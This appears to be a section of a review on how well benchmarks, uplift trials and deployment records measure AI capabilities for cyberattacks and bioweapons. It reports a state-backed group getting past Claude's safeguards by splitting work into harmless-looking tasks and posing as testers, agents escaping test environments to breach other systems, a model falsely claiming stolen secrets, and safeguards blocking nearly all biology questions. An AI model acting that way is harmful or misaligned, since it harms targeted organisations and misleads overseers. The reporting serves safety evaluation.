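### An espionage campaign with about thirty targets

An attacker can also check results easily, for example by testing whether a stolen password works. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known example of an attack carried out largely by AI. In September 2025 the company noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

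The campaign targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a few. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The AI examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the AI. They also stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve a move from examining a system to attacking it, or to decide which data to take. If those percentages reflect working time, and the AI's share took none of the attackers' time, the same people could run five to ten times as many intrusions.

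Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or claiming to have obtained secrets that were public. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because people had to check the results. But a false claim of success harms an attacker much less than it harms a volunteer maintainer, who may spend a day investigating a flaw that doesn't exist.

Anthropic named no victims and published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its account. It could see what the attackers did with Claude, but not everything they did without it, so the share of 80% to 90% may be too high. The company also sells AI for defence, so it benefits if customers believe they need it. On the other hand, investigators can describe only the campaigns they detect, and a more careful group might have gone unnoticed.

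The campaign took place more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Separately, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that AI agents left test environments and breached other organisations' systems, Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### When one success is enough

A 30% success rate on a simulated network could overstate the danger if real defenders would have stopped the intruder, or understate it if the intruder can keep trying, or move on to other targets, until something works.

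A small chance of success against each target can become a large chance of at least one success across many, as with a request sent to many employees. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of breaching each of 30 independent organisations has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. This does little for a spy who wants the plans of one particular aircraft, but it greatly helps a criminal looking for anyone who will pay a ransom. Before AI agents, the skilled labour needed for each attempt limited how many targets such a criminal could try.

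Repeated attempts on a single target depend on whether the defenders notice. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. If the attempts are independent and the attacker never gives up, the chance of eventually getting in is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 10%, the results are:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Chance of eventually getting in |
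|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

AISI's ranges correspond to the first row, because setting off alarms has no consequences in them. On a well-guarded network, an attacker may get only one or two chances, so the average success rate matters more than the best of many attempts. These two measures can differ widely. In Irregular's tests of long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average but solved 6 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Astra averaged 59% and solved 9 at least once.

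Repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent, as GPT-5's runs on METR's tasks showed. Even so, persistence helps most in finding software flaws, because an attacker can download a program and test it in private, where defenders can't see the failures. Scores for finding and exploiting flaws in real software are therefore likely to be a better guide to real attacks than scores on simulated networks. An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach a machine that runs the software, avoid detection and find something worth stealing.

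The tests probably overstate the danger to a particular well-defended organisation and understate it for the many weakly defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would show how quickly success rates fall when defenders are watching.

Defenders can also make cheap repeated attempts, and they can start before a program is released. Epoch AI thinks the most capable models have probably mostly helped defence so far, because their makers restrict access and the number of serious flaws being disclosed and patched has risen sharply. That advantage may not last. AISI found in July 2026 that leading models anyone can download performed about as well on its cyber tests as restricted models from four to seven months earlier, though it made the comparison before any downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview. Five months into Glasswing, more than 2,000 of the flaws reported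 to maintainers still had no confirmed fix.

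## How well each kind of measurement indicates usable power

People who release, buy or regulate a model usually can't wait for a record like Glasswing's, which was still mostly a backlog after five months. They rely on quicker evidence, and each kind leaves out something different.

| Measurement | Covers the whole job? | Shows what users achieve without AI? | Who grades | Can it still register improvement? | Time to a result | Use or threat it represents |
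|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | No | No | Answer key | Barely | Hours | Asking for advice |
| Automated agent tasks | Only what a program can check | No | Program | On the newest sets | Days | AI acting alone |
| Time horizons | Well-defined technical tasks | No | Mostly programs | Until long tasks run out | Weeks | AI acting alone for longer |
| Work judged by people | One finished product | No, only what a professional achieved | Experts | Yes | Weeks | Handing a job to AI |
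| Uplift trials | Several linked steps | Yes | Experts or lab tests | Yes, unless nearly everyone fails | Months | A person with AI help |
| User surveys | Whatever users remember | Only as users imagine it | The users | Yes, in vague units | Weeks | Everyday use |
| Deployment records | Yes | Rarely | Clients, maintainers, investigators | Yes | Months or years | Use that has already happened |

Only uplift trials routinely show what similar people achieve without AI. Exams and paid projects often compare a model with experts, but how much a shopkeeper or a criminal gains from the model depends on what they could already do with a search engine.

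Human graders judge more of the work than a program can, but their standards are hard to inspect. Brand and Burnham found little information on what helps GDPval and Remote Labor Index graders think like a paying client instead of judging by appearance.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it. Trials can have the opposite problem of being too hard, as in the laboratory trial, which almost nobody finished.

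### Tests that agree with one another

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks. Its data cover 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and 96 of them have scores on all twelve. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks agree about 80% of the time on which of two randomly chosen models is better.

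Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 would score below any current model on almost any test, so including it raises every correlation. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for half of the variation in the main factor that the benchmarks share. Benchmarks probably agree less about the current leading models, which are the ones a buyer is choosing between.

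Four of Zhu's benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or tasks for agents, but they did not form a distinct group. Zhu could predict a model's score on them slightly better from three numbers summarising its other scores than from one. The gain was less than 4% of the variation in scores, and with a different family of prediction methods, one number predicted better than three. A high score on imitation work therefore adds only a little information to a model's general scores.

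The fact that benchmarks predict each other doesn't show that they predict anything else. Nearly all of them give clear instructions and have answers that someone can grade, so they could agree closely and all fail to measure how well a model copes with a confused client. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, points out that few if any have been properly validated. A new benchmark that agrees with an old one may therefore just share its faults.

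How far the agreement between benchmark scores extends beyond benchmarks depends on its cause. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that models may have a general ability, somewhat like IQ, or that companies may work separately on every field they expect customers to care about. In the second case, good scores in mathematics and coding would reveal little about a model's ability in a field its developer had neglected.

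Correcting a benchmark's faulty questions does not necessarily make it better at predicting performance on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four well-known tests of common sense, revised versions of them, and eight other tasks that should require common sense. They checked whether the common-sense scores improved predictions based on a model's size and its results on unrelated tests. The scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks, such as tracking what a person mistakenly believes. The revised tests mostly ranked the models as the originals had, and predicted no better. The study used older, freely downloadable models, and some of the eight tasks had only a few dozen questions, so it could have missed weaker relationships.

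### Better models, same quality of work

A more direct check is whether a model's own performance predicts what people achieve with it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took an average of 26 minutes, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Merali also had models do the analysis and writing tasks alone.

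Working alone, the models scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.52 on the same tasks without AI and about 4.35 with it, no matter how powerful their model was. People using weak models improved on the models' answers, while people using the strongest models did worse than those models did alone.

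Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or roughly two minutes out of 25. A manager could therefore have used a test of the models alone as some guide to the speed of assisted work, but not to its quality.

Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the best answers towards their own level. They may also have described only part of the task to the model, so that it never gave its best answer. Participants had an incentive to do well, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30. If they were evenly divided, each model had only about 36 users, so a small improvement in quality could have gone undetected. The models also lacked most of the tools that current agents have.

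Results can differ in other kinds of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali's earlier experiment with translators, reports that earnings per minute rose by 16.1% for each tenfold increase in training compute. Those earnings depended on speed as well as quality, so this result doesn't conflict with the later experiment.

The gap between a strong model and a weak one can also narrow when people use them. *ChatBench* (2025) compared the accuracy of models answering benchmark questions alone with that of users working with those models. With GPT-4o, users did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. Comparing the scores the models get alone would therefore tend to overstate how much a user gains by switching from the small model to the large one.

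Nobody can yet calculate the correlation between virology scores and success in the laboratory, because there has been only one large trial. The evidence on revenue is also weak. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no significant relationship between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used AI. But the revenue figures date from before those employees began using ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI raised revenue. Epoch AI hopes that a point on its capabilities index might one day correspond to an amount of revenue, but it has not established this.

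### The right order at the wrong level

A measurement can rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of what each can do. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a test, and complete 2%, 4% and 9% of real jobs. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but someone who takes 90% as the third model's chance of completing a job overestimates it by a factor of ten. The AI judge of freelance projects likewise ranked models almost correctly but accepted more than twice as much of their work as people did.

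Knowing which model ranks higher is enough for a buyer choosing between two at the same price, but a government that wants to know whether novices could make a virus needs to know how capable the models are. Rankings can also change easily when models have similar scores. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

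One trial can help researchers turn a benchmark ranking into an estimate of usable power. If they know how much one model helped people in a laboratory, they can use benchmarks to judge whether later models are likely to help more. Such an estimate can go out of date, though, as the AI judge's settings did when newer models arrived.

### What a trial costs and how late it arrives

In an article for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, proposes that companies keep running benchmarks on every model while a separate programme of trials, perhaps two a year at first, checks what the scores mean in practice.

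Money is a smaller obstacle to running a trial than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A benchmark is easy to rerun on a new model, but companies used these benchmarks largely to show that models were still worse than experts, and Righetti notes that most stop serving this purpose within months. The bigger obstacle to running a trial is finding people who can organise it well.

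The price depends on how small an effect the trial has to detect. By the earlier calculation, a repeat would need 800 to 1,000 people per group to distinguish a 10% completion rate from 6.6%. If costs rose in proportion to the number of people, it would cost $20 million to $25 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower.

The time a trial takes is harder to reduce. Companies typically release a model a few days or weeks after finishing it, but the laboratory trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. In eight months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows nearly fivefold.

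Righetti therefore proposes relying on occasional trials only where a company can correct a mistake. When a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than the company thought, the company can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on its own computers, but not if people have already downloaded it.

Few developers had run such trials by the time the laboratory study began. The Future of Life Institute examined seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial with human participants.

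### What trials and records miss

An uplift trial measures a model together with its users' skill at using it. Participants may still be learning how to ask useful questions when the trial ends, while someone with a serious purpose could practise for months. Others may also build better tools around the model after its release. In either case, the trial understates what the model will later make possible. Righetti doesn't claim this always happens, since trials could also overstate the effect.

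Researchers can study what practised users achieve with a model by pairing participants with experts in using language models. Anthropic describes an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in which five biologists were each paired with such an expert and given 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell them apart from the other three.

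That result suggests that skilled help with the model makes up for much of a biologist's missing expertise. But the exercise had only five teams, and both the specialists and the generalists it compared had AI. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Their ratings are judgements, like those in METR's survey of technical workers.

Deployment records come from real use, but they depend on someone noticing and reporting what happened. A company may announce a project that AI finished early and not mention the projects it abandoned. Criminals have good reason to hide their successes, and their failed attempts often go unnoticed too. If investigators knew of 30 attempts to make a weapon with AI and all had failed, the true success rate could still be close to 10%, because at that rate 30 independent attempts would all fail about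 4% of the time. Investigators also wouldn't know how many other people had tried.

For the worst harms, a conclusive deployment record would also come too late to be useful. These records are much better suited to frequent events that people can recover from, such as rejected code or unsatisfactory freelance work.

### How Anthropic sets its biology thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

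Automated tests provide part of the evidence. Anthropic set these marks for a notable result and reported how Mythos 5.1 compared in September 2026:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | More than 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | Success for all 10 viruses | Success for 1 |
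| Designing RNA sequences | Above three quarters of 57 human participants | Above the mark |

A passing score does not automatically show that a model has the capability being tested. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has reached the CB-1 threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It also doubts that its DNA test indicates whether a design would work in a laboratory, and plans to retire the test.

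High scores counted towards safeguards at the lower level. The decision on CB-2, the higher threshold, relied more on human judgement. Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants at designing RNA sequences, but experts who worked with it found that it had few new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic therefore concluded that it had not reached CB-2.

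Only a few people made that judgement. Two of the three chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic relied on so few experts and did not have another organisation check its conclusion. It also estimates that the people in the RNA test had two to ten times as many resources as the model, which could have lowered the model's score.

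A ranking may be enough for a less capable model. Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku scored well below larger models that Anthropic had already judged to be under CB-2, so it concluded that Haiku was under CB-2 too. This reasoning is sound only if the judgement about the larger models was correct.

Anthropic also uses a fixed threshold for a different risk, that AI could replace its researchers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether 85% is the right threshold.

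OpenAI had more direct evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework than it could get for a biology rating, because a company can safely have a model attack real software on a computer it controls. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could make and release a deadly virus, so biology thresholds have to rely on substitutes for that test.

### Acting before a trial confirms the risk

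The main argument for acting on scores is that safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waits until a trial reveals a danger may have none ready. Developers can also loosen a safeguard that proves unnecessary, so adding one too early does less lasting harm than failing to prevent an outbreak. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

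Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate rose by 0.4 percentage points if a new trial found a large benefit from AI. An extra 0.4% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion. If safeguards prevented a tenth of that, they would be worth $400 million in a single year. This figure is very rough, since the middle half of the forecasters' original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

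The case against restricting models because of their scores is that scores can mislead, as they did before the laboratory trial, and that safeguards also do harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. People using the model to study diseases lost its help too. If such restrictions delayed even one important treatment, they could cost more than $400 million. They might also prevent less than a tenth of the risk, because most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study easily obtained sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

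Some of this disagreement goes away if, as Righetti suggests, developing a safeguard and switching it on are separate decisions. Scores are good enough evidence to start development, which costs a company money but doesn't restrict researchers. They also justify narrow restrictions that affect few people. Blocking nearly all of biology needs stronger evidence, or at least a quick way to exempt legitimate researchers.

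Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed accounts to significance tests partly because they think regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But Anthropic's thresholds require one for each model it releases. A detailed account can show which safeguard would help, but a company also needs to know when to use that safeguard.

Companies could agree in advance on a trial result that would trigger stricter safeguards. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find. By the formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6% takes about 80 people per group, almost exactly the size of the 2025 trial. A trigger that high would make regular trials affordable, but the trials would often miss smaller gains, which could still be dangerous if thousands of people attempted the task.
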